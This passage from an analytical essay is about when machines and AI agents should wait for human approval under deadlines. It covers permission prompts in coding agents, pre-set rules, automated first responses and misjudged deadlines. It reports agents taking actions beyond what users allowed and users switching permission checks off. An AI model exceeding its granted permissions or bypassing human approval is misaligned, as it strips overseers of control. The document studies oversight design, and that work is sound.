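More information made people slower and more careful. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be chance. With a 25-second deadline, more than half of the answers to the short prompt would arrive in time, but fewer than half of the answers to either of the two fullest prompts would. When time is short, the short prompt can therefore be the better choice, even though people answer it less carefully.

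These times count only from when a person is looking at the prompt, but in ordinary use that person may be in a meeting or asleep. If someone takes 5 minutes to notice a request, saving 20 seconds of reading makes little difference. Nobody appears to have published reliable field data on how long agents' requests wait for an answer, so a realistic F(D) is not available.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring the missing stages by recording how long approvals take and, when an agent hands over a task, how long it takes until a person acknowledges it and until that person is competently in control.

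There is better evidence on how carefully people answer in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

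If these people approve 97 percent of safe actions, asking them is worth about 4.4 early in a session, even with no deadline. After 50 prompts it is worth slightly less than 4, so the machine would do as well without asking. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and did not publish response times.

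### Asking earlier

The simplest way for a machine to get a human decision in time is to ask sooner. In the driver example, extending D from 2 to 4 seconds raises the value of waiting from 2.1 to 6.4.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modeled when an agent should pause for the user to check its work during a task with many steps. If the agent asks only at the end, the user may have to search the whole history for the first mistake, and the agent must redo everything after it. Their model weighs the expected time for this searching and redoing against the time each check takes. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, so the agent completes the whole task correctly 32 percent of the time. If each check, inspection and repeated step takes equally long, the model places checks after the second, third and fifth steps but not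 after the fourth.

In an experiment with 48 people, intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The agents were simulated and made planned mistakes. The model also accounts only for time, so it would not require a check before an agent deletes a database, even though the deletion may be irreversible.

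The main objection to asking earlier is that the machine has less information. Some of its questions will concern problems that never arise, and each one takes the attention of someone who may be needed elsewhere. One software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and sometimes turned the permission checks off altogether. Asking too often can therefore make the answers worse as well as lengthen the queue.

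### Buying time

A machine can also postpone the deadline, as when a car slows down or a Friday agent moves a meeting by 15 minutes. In the driver example, if slowing down extends the deadline D from 2 to 4 seconds with a penalty of 1, waiting has a value of 5.4, which is higher than the value of acting at once.

Scerri and colleagues found that delaying a decision to give the user more time to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time doesn't help if the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached. They also found that one long delay can be better than many short ones. A single long delay would have avoided the group's 50 postponements.

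Holding is not always safe, and it can be disruptive. An aircraft on its take-off run can't pause, and a car that stops in a motorway lane as a minimal risk manoeuvre may be hit from behind. The disruption can also depend on how many machines hold at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Fortune reports Philip Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. A fleet that relies on stopping to ask for help needs a limit on how many cars may do so at once.

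### Deciding in advance

If a human has already set a rule, the machine doesn't have to wait. The rule can be better than a fresh decision even if it is cruder. In the example, a rule that is wrong 20 percent of the time is worth 5.6. With a 3-second deadline, asking a human who is wrong 10 percent of the time is worth 4.0, because about 40 percent of answers come too late.

Many AI agents already work this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which users specify which actions the agent may take, must ask about or may never take. Some agents act freely inside a restricted workspace and ask only when an action would reach beyond it. Scerri's users could also set limits, and some forbade their Friday agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

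But people are bad at predicting what they will want to forbid, and they tend to write rules that are too broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who permanently allows an agent to search files because it needs a price list. The same permission later lets the agent search the user's whole home directory. Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

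Li and colleagues built a tool that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the current project's folder. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. This makes it safer to decide in advance, but a rule can't cover every situation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4 percent of survey respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

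### Automating the first response

The machine can handle the urgent part and leave the rest to a human. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react, the system flies the avoidance manoeuvre itself.

The automated part can be very small. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as they received a ground warning, but they had left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, because a pilot would almost never want maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

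An AI model can itself be too slow for the first response. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), language models directing a humanoid robot took a median of 1.3 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command under normal conditions, but one safety rule had to be evaluated within half a second. The paper concludes that simple onboard monitors must handle such emergencies and the language model should make only slower decisions.

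A false signal can trigger an automated first response, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX. The first response can also limit what the human can do next. For example, a car that has braked hard can't easily return to the speed of the traffic behind it. Automating the first response therefore works best when a human can reverse it if it was a mistake.

### When the machine misjudges the deadline

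All of these remedies rely on a reasonable estimate of D. If the machine in the driver example estimates D at 4 seconds when it is 2, it will wait for a benefit of 6.4 and get 2.1 on average, about half of the 4 it would have gained by acting. If it estimates 2 seconds when D is 4, it will act and gain 4 instead of 6.4.

Using an average deadline can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the deadline D is equally likely to be 1 second or 5 seconds. A machine that plans for the average of 3 seconds calculates that waiting is worth 4.7, so it waits. But almost nobody answers within 1 second, so waiting is worth only 3.7, and the machine should have acted. It has to average the chance of an answer over the possible deadlines instead of averaging the deadlines first.

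Sometimes the machine does not detect that there is a deadline. Uber's test car in Tempe recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so it had no basis for requesting help earlier.

A machine that underestimates D will also bypass people who could have answered in time. This error is hard to find afterwards because, if the machine acts at once, its operators may never learn how long it could have waited. If it waits, they can see when the action lost its value.
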